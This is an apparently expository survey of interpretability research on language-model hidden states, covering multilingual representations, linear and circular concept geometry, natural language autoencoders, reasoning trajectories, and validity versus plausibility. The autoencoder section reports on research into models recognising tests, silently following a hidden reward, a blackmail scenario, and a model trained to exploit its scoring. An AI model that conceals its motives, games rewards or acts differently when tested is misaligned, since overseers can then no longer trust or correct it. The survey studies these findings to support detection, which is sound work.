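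### One code for many languages

Translation is a good test of stability because an English sentence and its Chinese version have almost no tokens in common. Wu and colleagues ran 5,260 such pairs through Llama-2, Llama-3, Baichuan-2 (trained mainly on Chinese text) and BLOOM (trained on a fairly balanced mix of languages). They computed the cosine similarity between the two sentences' hidden states at the last token. Since even unrelated texts can have similar states, they subtracted the average similarity of mismatched sentences. In all four models, translations were more similar than this baseline, most clearly in the middle layers. Mismatched sentences usually differ in topic too, so states that encode only the topic could produce the same result. A harder test would compare a sentence with translations that differ only in who does what to whom or in a negation.

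If languages share a code, that code might essentially be English. Wendler and colleagues raised this possibility in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024). They gave Llama-2 simple word tasks in other languages, such as repeating or translating a word, and applied the logit lens to its intermediate states. The lens gave the English word a higher probability than the same word in the output language, which became more probable only near the final layer.

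Wu and colleagues found the same with ordinary text. They gave Llama-3 passages from Chinese Wikipedia, 1,000 in all, each cut off before some word, and compared the lens's probabilities for the next Chinese token and its English translation. In the early layers, neither token's probability was above chance. From about 53% depth until just before the last layer, the English token was much more probable.

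Baichuan-2's intermediate states, by contrast, are closer to Chinese tokens, even when the input is English. In BLOOM, no language clearly dominates and the nearest tokens are mostly symbols without a clear meaning, yet translations still have similar states. The shared code therefore doesn't have to be closer to one language, but where it is, that language is the one that dominates the training data.

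Saying that the model "thinks in English" is too strong, even for Llama, because the logit lens only shows which vocabulary entries a state is closest to. A language-neutral state for the idea of writing would also have a closest entry, and in a model trained mostly on English, that entry may well be "write". The lens cannot distinguish such a state from one that represents the English word.

Interventions show that the model uses at least part of what the languages share. Wu and colleagues subtracted Llama-3's intermediate state for "Bad" from its state for "Good" and added the difference while the model continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. This shifted the sentiment of the continuations about as well as the same procedure with Spanish or Chinese words, usually with little loss of fluency or relevance. Later layers evidently respond to a direction taken from English words even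 when the model is writing in another language. But sentiment is a coarse property, and this result doesn't show that finer distinctions transfer as well.

Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment with arithmetic. After "4=1+", the model should write "3". They added a vector for "two" minus "three", derived from English phrases, to the state at the plus sign. At the best strength, the output changed as intended for more than 90% of 846 expressions. In this example, the model wrote "2" and then "+1", which makes the equation true again. Wu and colleagues see the repair as a sign that the intervention reached the model's reasoning. But the "2" is part of the model's input when it writes the rest, so it could have worked out from "4=1+2" that 1 was missing. The safer conclusion is that a vector derived from English number words can change which digit the model writes. They also intervened fairly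 late in the network, at 78% depth in Llama-3 and 94% in Llama-2, so the experiment tells us little about the middle layers.

### Directions, circles and curved surfaces

Adding "Good" minus "Bad" can only work on many texts if sentiment varies along roughly the same direction in all of them. The linear representation hypothesis extends this to concepts in general. Suppose that four words have these invented states:

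| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Commoner | man (1, 1) | woman (1, 3) |
| Royal | king (4, 1) | queen (4, 3) |

The step from "man" to "woman" is (0, 2), and so is the step from "king" to "queen". A probe can read gender from the second number regardless of rank, and adding (0, 2) to "king" gives "queen" without changing the rank.

In 2023, Park, Choe and Veitch made the hypothesis precise in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They separated three claims that researchers had often treated as one: that pairs of words differing in one concept differ by parallel vectors, that a linear probe can read the concept, and that adding a vector changes the concept in the output without changing others. All three hold in the table, and they proved how the claims are connected in a language model.

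A model's behaviour does not determine which concept directions are perpendicular, although people often say that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions. A logit is the dot product of a final state h and an unembedding vector g, so doubling the first entry of every h and halving the first entry of every g leaves all the logits unchanged. But this change turns the perpendicular state directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose dot product is 3. Park and colleagues therefore defined a different inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular by design. With it, the same direction can be used both to read a concept from the state and to steer the model.

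The hypothesis underlies much of the work on hidden states, including the search for a direction of truth and proposals that logical form lies in the changes between states. But it doesn't hold for every concept. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months too. If Monday is at (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1 and each later day is a seventh of a turn further on, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), but the step from Tuesday to Wednesday is (−0.85, 0.19), so no single vector means "one day later". The seven steps add up to zero, so averaging them to get a steering direction would give the zero vector. Rotating by a seventh of a turn, however, moves any day to the next. Engels and colleagues also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and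 found that the models use them to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

A linear probe would not reveal the circle. A straight line can separate each day's point from the other six, so seven linear probes, one per day, could identify the day perfectly. Success with linear probes therefore does not show that a concept is a single direction.

The circle is a simple example of the more general idea that states lie on curved surfaces, or manifolds, with far fewer dimensions than the space around them. For this reason, Cheng and colleagues chose a method that works on curved surfaces. Their low estimates of intrinsic dimension fit the idea but do not prove it, since a flat plane in a space of 4,096 dimensions would also have a low intrinsic dimension. If the surfaces are curved, a long step in a straight line will end at a state the model never produces on its own,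 which may be one reason strong steering tends to produce garbled text. A weaker linear hypothesis could still hold, because the circle lies in a flat plane and a state can be the sum of parts from several such planes and lines.

### Turning a state into prose

Probes and directions only find what someone thought to look for, and sparse autoencoders assume that a state is a sum of directions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describe a method without either restriction. ("Activations" here are hidden states.) It uses three copies of the same language model:

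1. The target model, which stays fixed, processes a text. Researchers record its hidden state h at one token, typically about two thirds of the way through the layers.
2. The verbalizer gets a prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with h, suitably scaled, in place of one token's starting vector. It writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor, which lacks the layers after the one that h came from, reads only this description. A learned linear map and offset turn its final state into a guess, ĥ.
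4. Training compares ĥ with h. It makes descriptions that led to good guesses more likely, and adjusts the reconstructor to guess better.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here E is the average over many states and h̄ is the mean state. Always guessing the mean gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

This goal doesn't require readable English, and in early experiments some runs drifted into gibberish while the FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a language model would be attending to at a given point in a text. This brings the FVE to 0.3–0.4, and the main training raises it to 0.6–0.8, which still leaves 20% to 40% of the variance missing from the description.

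In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' examples, Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit, and the line did end in "rabbit". To test whether this plan affected the output, they edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model along the difference between the two results. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

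The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two resulting vectors. This made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did. The result is better evidence that the description captured something that influenced the answer, but the setting is fragile, because the original behaviour did not reappear when the researchers used Anthropic's public interface.

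Anthropic has used the method mainly to look for things that Claude represents but does not mention. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions indicated that the model had recognised a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, but in under 1% of real conversations. The researchers counted a transcript if any of 50 sampled tokens had such a description, so the percentages are useful for comparing settings but are a poor measure of how strongly the model suspected a test. As expected, rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried. The method also misses cases. In a blackmail scenario, it flagged fewer transcripts than the model's written reasoning did.

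In another test, auditing agents had to work out the hidden motive of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its scoring system. Anthropic reports that agents with the descriptions succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

### How far to trust the descriptions

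The descriptions often contain plainly false details. For the carrot poem, one quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that was nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than specific ones, and that claims repeated at several tokens were more reliable. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking any finding by other means. That is sensible, but they could measure accuracy only for claims about the text, because there is no original against which to check a claim about what the model is planning.

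Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how often descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models made unsupported claims. They had a separate language model split each description into single claims and check them against the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the source or had no support in it. Some of these may be reasonable guesses about what comes next in the text, but many are wrong. For example, one text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a description of it gave "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

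The same descriptions also contain much correct information. A model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues also tested whether descriptions distinguish closely related texts, such as the two about Alice and Bob. They measured how many times more probability a reader gives the right answer after seeing the description of the right text instead of the similar one. This ratio rose over training from roughly 2–3 to 3–11. The descriptions therefore capture more than the topic, and they distinguish similar texts better as training proceeds, though they continue to invent details.

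More training does not seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed about flat. When Lek and colleagues retrained the method on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects became more common as reconstruction improved.

The training score rewards a description for helping the reconstructor, whether or not it is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough to identify a state while describing it wrongly. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, provides evidence for this from the released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B. He replaced 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions with false alternatives, one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes detectably affected the reconstruction. Dingeto notes that the test is insensitive, so the true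 share is probably higher. But reconstruction still worked when he paraphrased the descriptions and failed when he masked their content words, which suggests that the score depends mainly on the gist.

The verbalizer is a full language model, so even a true description of a state may contain inferences that the target model never made. Overly powerful probes have the same problem, since they can factor a number by themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and it matters most for the method's most interesting claims, which are about information the model encodes but doesn't output.

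In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essayist's native language. For almost every phrasing of the question, it did better with descriptions of its own hidden states than with the document itself. The verbalizer, the model that wrote the descriptions, had seen only the hidden states, so they must have carried the relevant cues in a form that Qwen3-8B could use more easily than the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the text also contained the cues.

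Bazzani and Mossing also tracked these abilities during training. All improved over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period and less often mentioned plausible methods for solving maths problems.

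## Logical form in the movement of hidden states

An argument keeps its meaning when it is translated into another language. Rewriting it about another subject changes nearly all of the meaning but can keep its logical form, the pattern that remains when letters replace the subject matter. For *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025), Zhou, Wang and colleagues built a collection of such patterns in natural deduction, a system in which each line of a proof is either assumed or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The table shows one of their nine-step patterns, with a shortened version of their weather example and a made-up software example. The arrow means "if ... then".

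| Step | Form | Weather | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → B | If moisture converges over the city, thunderclouds develop | If the tests pass, the build succeeds |
| 2 | B → C | If thunderclouds develop, heavy rain occurs | If the build succeeds, the release goes out |
| 3 | H(x) → J(x), for every x | Wherever a cold front passes, temperatures drop | Whichever server runs out of memory restarts |
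| 4 | H(a) | A cold front is passing the airport | Server 7 has run out of memory |
| 5 | A | Moisture is converging over the city | The tests pass |
| 6 | B, from 1 and 5 | Thunderclouds develop | The build succeeds |
| 7 | C, from 2 and 6 | Heavy rain occurs | The release goes out |
| 8 | J(a), from 3 and 4 | Temperatures drop at the airport | Server 7 restarts |
| 9 | C and J(a), from 7 and 8 | Heavy rain occurs and temperatures drop at the airport | The release goes out and server 7 restarts |

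The two arguments share almost no content words, but anyone who accepts steps 1 to 5 of either one has to accept the rest. If hidden states encode logical form, some property of the states should be the same for both texts. Zhou and colleagues propose that this property is the states' movement. In their account, topic and language determine where the states lie, and logic determines how they change from one step to the next.

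### Position, velocity and curvature

To test this, they had GPT-5 write 30 patterns of 8 to 16 steps and put each into words for 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, which gave 2,430 texts. They ran the texts through six Qwen and LLaMA models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each step t, they averaged the last layer's states over the step's tokens to get one vector, y(t). Because of attention, this vector also depends on the earlier steps.

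The position at step t is y(t) itself, and the velocity is the difference y(t) − y(t−1), which has a direction as well as a length. Menger curvature measures how sharply the path bends. It is one divided by the radius R of the circle through three successive positions:

curvature = 1/R = 2 sin θ / ‖y(t+1) − y(t−1)‖

Here θ is the angle between the two successive velocities, and the denominator is the straight-line distance from the first point to the third. Suppose the three positions are (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4). The path makes a right-angled turn, so sin θ is 1, and the first and third points are 5 apart. The curvature is 2/5, or 0.4, and the circle has a radius of 2.5. Three points on a straight line would give a curvature of 0. Moving the third point to (3, 1) would keep the right angle but raise the curvature to 0.63. Zhou and colleagues prefer this measure to a plain cosine because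 it depends on the lengths of the steps as well as the angle between them.

They then compared pairs of texts. For position and velocity, similarity is the average cosine between corresponding steps, and for curvature it is the correlation between the two texts' series of values. The results for Qwen3 0.6B were:

| Quantity | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
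| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Position, steps shuffled | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Velocity, steps shuffled | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Curvature, steps shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The other models gave similar results. For shared logic, similarities ranged from 0.15 to 0.19 for velocity and from 0.46 to 0.58 for curvature. Zhou and colleagues conclude that language models have internalised logic, mostly by learning to predict the next token. They present this as evidence against the view that these models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine text without understanding it.

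### Logic or sentence form

Part of this result follows from the subtraction alone. Language and topic stay the same throughout a text, so anything they add equally to every step cancels out in the velocity. Only the differences between steps remain, and these could come from the steps' logical roles but also from the kinds of sentences that express them.

In this corpus, logical form and wording go together. In the paper's printed examples, conditional premises begin with "If" and general rules with "For any", whether the topic is weather or finance. Derived steps cite earlier ones by number, as in "From [1] and [5]", and the German versions cite the same numbers. If the models saw these citations, texts with the same pattern shared tokens at the same steps. Sentence length may matter too. An average over a few tokens varies more than an average over many, so short steps could produce bigger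 jumps, and texts with the same pattern tend to have their short steps in the same places.

Function words can also redirect hidden states on their own. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) found that connectives such as "and" and "that" are often easy to predict as words, yet they shift the hidden state in a direction that its recent movement did not predict.

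Shuffling the steps doesn't help show whether the similarity comes from logic or sentence form. If each text gets its own random order, a conditional premise in one text lines up with a conclusion in another, so the similarity would disappear in either case.

The velocity figures are also small for a claim that logic governs velocity. If each velocity were the sum of a shared part and an unrelated remainder, a cosine of 0.17 would mean that the shared part made up about a sixth of its squared length. Measuring at the last layer is a further limitation. Wu and colleagues found, in their work on translation, that states for the same content in different languages were most alike in the middle layers. The 0.85 for shared language may therefore be specific to the last layer, and the same measurements halfway through the network could give quite different results.

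Damirchi and colleagues describe the finding as one about logical validity, but the experiment could not test that. The corpus was meant to contain only valid proofs, so there were no invalid ones to compare them with. The models also only read the proofs, and Zhou and colleagues say that they cannot relate their measures to accuracy because they did not study what models generate. (Villuri and colleagues later turned the same corpus into their test of validity judgments.)

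Two kinds of new text would separate logic from sentence form. The first would keep the logic but vary the sentences, for example by changing "If moisture converges over the city, thunderclouds develop" to "Converging moisture is enough to produce thunderclouds over the city". The second would keep the types of sentence and their order but break the logic. For example, step 5 could become "Thunderclouds are developing" and step 6 "Moisture converges over the city", which no longer follows. If logic controls the movement, velocities should stay similar in the first case and diverge in the second.

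*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) used similar controls to study a related question, whether hidden states distinguish the operations in a model's written reasoning. It compared probes with classifiers that saw only the words or only the position in the text. The words carried much of the information, but the hidden states added to it. The paper also compared passages with similar vocabulary. The median effect favoured the operation over the shared words for all eight operations, and the confidence interval excluded zero for five. These results give some support to the idea that hidden states encode more than wording, but an operation in a chain of reasoning is not the same as the logical form of a proof.

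Logic and style are also hard to separate in interventions. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B along directions common to reasoning in words and in symbols. The steered model used "know" 33.5% less often and logical connectives 4.8% more often, so these directions affect at least the style of the reasoning.

Some researchers already use curvature as a measure of logical consistency. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) reports that curvature similarity stayed stable in BERT as reasoning got deeper, but drifted in a decoder-only Qwen model. It concludes that encoders, which process text in both directions, preserve logical structure better. Without a control for sentence form, however, the drift could instead reflect how each architecture handles longer or more varied text.

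### Movement from layer to layer

Zhou and colleagues measure how the hidden state at a fixed layer changes from one step of the text to the next. But their project page describes a flow across layers, which is a different quantity. For a fixed token, the velocity across layers is h(l+1) − h(l), which is exactly what one layer adds to the residual stream.

Papers use the word "curvature" even less consistently. Damirchi and colleagues mainly use it for the cosine between the updates of two successive layers, which is 1 for a straight path and −1 for a reversal. Menger curvature, by contrast, is 0 for a straight path. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) computes the same kind of cosine as Damirchi and colleagues, but between successive turns of a conversation at a single intermediate layer.

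Damirchi and colleagues tested whether movement across layers distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. They gave a model a question followed by one candidate answer and recorded its hidden states at every token and layer. On LLaMA 3.1 8B, speed (the length of each update) worked better than measures such as acceleration and curvature. But no measure consistently matched the accuracy of choosing the candidate to which the model gave the highest length-adjusted probability. The results were even less consistent on Qwen 2.5 14B. These measures reduce each update to a single number, so they lose most of the information about its direction.

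Damirchi and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on the updates themselves. They used an LSTM, a recurrent network that takes in vectors one at a time and keeps a running summary. For a text of 50 tokens and a model with 32 layers, it would process 1,600 updates in order. They trained it on one dataset at a time and tested it on eight others, alongside a linear probe on a middle layer. Trained on ARC-Challenge, a collection of school science questions, the LSTM averaged 79.3% accuracy on the other datasets, compared with 70.5% for the probe. Its average was higher than the probe's for all eight training sets, by 0.8 to 11.7 points, with a mean of 5.7.

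Most of this advantage came from two test sets, BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, and StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a story. Without them, the mean advantage falls from 5.7 points to 0.8. Damirchi and colleagues call the LSTM's losses to the probe marginal, but some were large. After training on SocialIQA, the LSTM scored 55.7% on CommonsenseQA, where the probe scored 72.2%. Oddly, the LSTM scored 96.9% on BoolQ when trained on ARC-Challenge, but 85.1% when trained on BoolQ itself. That result needs an explanation before anyone can treat it as evidence of a general signature of truth.

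It is also unclear that movement is the useful part. The updates at a token add up to its final state minus its starting vector, so a network that can add them up can recover most of what the states contain. Damirchi and colleagues trained the same LSTM on the states instead of the updates, with mixed results:

| Training set | Probe | LSTM on updates | LSTM on states |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5% | 79.3% | 83.6% |
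| ARC-Easy | 71.0% | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1% | 76.8% | 69.9% |

Using the whole sequence helped more consistently. With only a middle layer as input, the LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge averaged 70.4% accuracy on other datasets, no better than the probe. A network that received all the updates but not their order reached 73.2%.

Damirchi and colleagues say that the classifier detects "reasoning validity", but these datasets label answers as correct or incorrect. Most of the questions are about science and everyday life, where an answer can be correct without following from anything in the prompt.

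### Movement while a model reasons

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured how far the state moves between neighbouring tokens and between neighbouring layers during this reasoning. Their score, StALT, averages the distance between tokens, with more weight on the layers that change the state most:

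StALT = average over t of Σₗ W(t, l) · ‖h(t, l) − h(t−1, l)‖

Here h(t, l) is the state at token t after layer l, and the weights W(t, l) are the softmax of the distances that the layers move that state. If two layers move the state by 1 and 3, their weights are 0.12 and 0.88. If the states after those layers are 4 and 10 away from the previous token's states, the token adds 0.12 × 4 + 0.88 × 10, or about 9.3, to the score. Computing the score requires no training or labels.

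On maths and science problems, correct solutions by reasoning models tended to have higher scores. But they also tended to be shorter, and counting tokens often predicted correctness about as well as the scores did. The table gives the AUROC of both methods on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The last two models are not reasoning models.

| Model | MATH-500, StALT | MATH-500, length | GPQA, StALT | GPQA, length |
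|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Among Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 solutions of similar length, StALT still predicted which were correct, so it probably measures more than length. But difficulty could also explain this, because a hard question can affect both the hidden states and the chance of a wrong answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this with probes on the hidden states of models that run the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, the states added little to a baseline that included difficulty when predicting correctness across different questions,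 although they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

Furuya and Tanimura also varied how much reasoning Qwen3-4B had to do itself. StALT was lowest in the base model, higher after reasoning-oriented training, and highest with thinking mode on. When the prompt supplied part or all of a worked solution, the score fell among both correct and incorrect answers. They take these results as evidence that the score tracks internal computation, which is plausible. But when they fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to the same problems, accuracy rose slightly while StALT steadily fell, so better answers don't require more movement. These experiments changed the prompt or the model's weights, not the hidden states directly, so they don't show whether the movement itself contributes to a correct answer.

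In *Beyond Scalars*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked last-layer states from token to token, using only the eight directions that best separated correct from incorrect reasoning in labelled examples. In correct reasoning, the states covered more net distance per token and turned less sharply. For DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, these two measures together gave an AUROC of 0.81 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 0.83 on GPQA. A logistic-regression probe reached 0.80 and 0.76.

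Solution length could also explain part of this result. Net distance per token is the distance between the first and last states divided by the number of tokens, so it falls as a solution gets longer unless that distance grows in proportion. Jiang and colleagues did not include length among the methods compared in their main results.

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues found that the hidden states for correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems follow similar paths at first and diverge at late steps. By then, the model may already have written the mistake, or most of the answer, so the hidden states might add little to what a reader could notice in the text.

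Finally, reasoning looks more like a zigzag than a smooth flow from one token to the next. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) found that successive movements of last-layer states in two Llama 3 models had an average cosine of about −0.4, so each movement tended to partly reverse the one before. Anderson suggests that this happens because attention and feed-forward layers push in opposite directions. But states drawn independently from the same distribution would also give an average cosine of about −0.5, because the middle of any three states is the end of one movement and the start of the next. Zhou and colleagues averaged the states over whole steps, which hides most of this zigzag. They assume that the averages lie on a smooth curve, and acknowledge that no experiment can rigorously verify this assumption because text comes in discrete pieces.

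## Validity and its confusion with plausibility

To test whether hidden states distinguish good arguments from bad ones, researchers need invalid arguments, which the corpus of Zhou and colleagues lacked, and conclusions whose truth doesn't give the answer away. Syllogisms, which draw a conclusion about three categories from two premises, make it easy to write all four combinations. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, give these examples:

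| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. |
| Invalid | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. |

An argument as a whole is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. (The valid examples assume that every category has at least one member.) The argument that starts with "No dogs are cats" is invalid even though all three of its statements are true. An argument of the same form can have true premises, "No roses are cats" and "No daisies are cats", and a false conclusion, "Some roses are daisies".

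Truth and plausibility are properties of single statements. Plausibility is how well a statement fits what is true in the real world. It is normally a matter of degree, and a false statement such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" can be quite plausible. Bertolazzi and colleagues simplify by counting a conclusion as plausible if it is true and implausible if it is false.

### The content effect

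People tend to accept an argument when they believe its conclusion. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reported the same bias, called the content effect, in language models.

To measure it, Bertolazzi and colleagues took all 64 types of premise pair and filled them with ten sets of nested categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines. They did this once with true conclusions and once with false ones, which gave 1,280 syllogisms, about 42% of them valid. Ten models from the Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, had to reply with only "valid" or "invalid". If A is a model's accuracy on one of the four groups, the content effect is

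CE = ½ [A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible) + A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible)]

It is 0 if plausibility makes no difference on average and 1 if plausibility alone decides every verdict. Qwen2.5-32B had accuracies of 100.00%, 60.92%, 98.04% and 67.50%, in the order of the formula, so

CE = ½ [(1.0000 − 0.6092) + (0.9804 − 0.6750)] = ½ [0.3908 + 0.3054] = 0.348

The other models' content effects ranged from 0.063 (Qwen3-32B) to 0.418 (Qwen2.5-7B). When Qwen2.5-32B reasoned step by step before answering, its content effect fell to 0.096. Small differences between scores mean little, because the test set has only 384 arguments. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes an entry in a competition on this problem, gives a similar warning about the competition's ranking score.

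The content effect does not reveal whether plausibility makes a model worse at telling valid from invalid arguments or just readier to say "valid". Psychologists have argued over the same question about people. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and found that believable conclusions mostly make people readier to say "valid". On average they don't change how well people distinguish the two kinds of argument, though this varies with reasoning ability. The next table shows how often people in a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard accepted each kind of argument, and how often Qwen2.5-32B did in its own test:

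| Argument | People | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 92% | 100% |
| Invalid, plausible | 92% | 32.5% |
| Valid, implausible | 46% | 61% |
| Invalid, implausible | 8% | 2% |

A plausible conclusion raises the model's acceptance of valid arguments by 39 points and of invalid ones by about 31. That looks more like a lower threshold for accepting an argument as valid than a failure to follow it.

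### Two directions and how they interact

Bertolazzi and colleagues next looked for the source of the effect in the hidden states. They recorded the state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model's answer. At each layer, the validity direction is the mean state when the model answered "valid" minus the mean state when it answered "invalid". For the plausibility direction, they had the model label 1,056 single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", as true or false, and subtracted the mean state for "false" answers from the mean for "true" ones. They sorted the states by the model's answers, whether or not they were correct, to study what the model treats as valid or true.

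They then tried to reverse the model's answers by subtracting the validity direction when the answer was "valid" and adding it when the answer was "invalid". This flipped nearly every answer when done in late layers, but almost none in early layers. Steering plausibility judgments with the plausibility direction gave the same pattern.

The success in late layers is not very surprising, because the direction is by construction the average difference between states that lead to one answer and states that lead to the other, and few layers remain that could undo the change. The failure in early layers doesn't show that they lack information about validity. The intervention changes only the last token's state, and the model may still hold what it needs at earlier positions, such as the words of the conclusion. So the experiment shows at what depth the last token's state starts to control the answer,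 but gives little evidence about what the middle layers encode.

In the layers where steering worked well, the validity and plausibility directions were fairly similar. Their average cosine similarity was 0.53 to 0.64 across Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, with and without step-by-step reasoning (one passage of the paper puts the lower end at 0.48). For comparison, Bertolazzi and colleagues measured the validity direction's similarity to two control concepts: whether a request is harmless, and whether the first of two words names the broader category, as "trees" does next to "pines". The similarity was 0.10 to 0.13 for one and −0.12 to −0.17 for the other.

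Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction also flipped the models' verdicts on validity, and doing the same with the validity direction flipped their verdicts on plausibility. In nine of the ten models, this flipped more than 75% of answers at one or more layers. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, the figure was about 50%.

Models whose validity and plausibility directions were more similar tended to have larger content effects. In a regression on 57 combinations of model and prompt, a 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect (p = 0.017). The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.10, and all 57 points come from the same ten models. Similarity also does not explain the largest difference in the data, because step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the content effect without significantly changing how similar the directions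 were.

### "Valid" or just "yes"

Because Bertolazzi and colleagues sorted the states by the model's answers, their validity and plausibility directions may partly encode the answer itself. "Valid" and "true" are both positive answers, as opposed to "invalid" and "false". If late layers represent all positive answers in a similar way, the two directions would be similar and would work across tasks even if the model represented validity and plausibility separately. The method also could not produce a validity direction for a model that always answers YES, although a probe can detect validity in such a model's states.

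The two control concepts only partly answer this objection. They show that the similarity doesn't come just from having two possible answers. It doesn't come from the vocabulary either, since the task about broader categories used the same nouns as the syllogisms. But the answers in that task, "hypernym" and "hyponym", don't express approval or rejection, and "harmless" expresses approval of a request rather than a claim. A better control would use "correct" and "incorrect" for something unrelated to truth or logic, such as whether a sentence has an even number of words. Another would have the model say "invalid" when the conclusion follows.

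Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, ran tests of this second kind. They gave models the same material with different instructions, for example asking whether an answer is correct and then whether it is incorrect. The judgment should stay the same while the reply changes from "yes" to "no". For each item, they subtracted the state under one instruction from the state under another. They then found the few directions, typically eight, that accounted for most of these differences, and called their span the expression subspace.

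Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, the first encoding the model's judgment of whether an answer is correct and the second encoding its reply. When asked "Is it correct?", the model has the state (1, 1) for correct answers and (−1, −1) for incorrect ones, so the difference of means is (2, 2). When asked "Is it incorrect?", it has (1, −1) for correct answers and (−1, 1) for incorrect ones. Both of these states score 0 along (2, 2), so that direction can't separate them, although the first number still encodes the judgment. Switching the question changes only the second number for a given answer. Removing that dimension from (2, 2) leaves (2, 0), which separates correct from incorrect answers for both questions.

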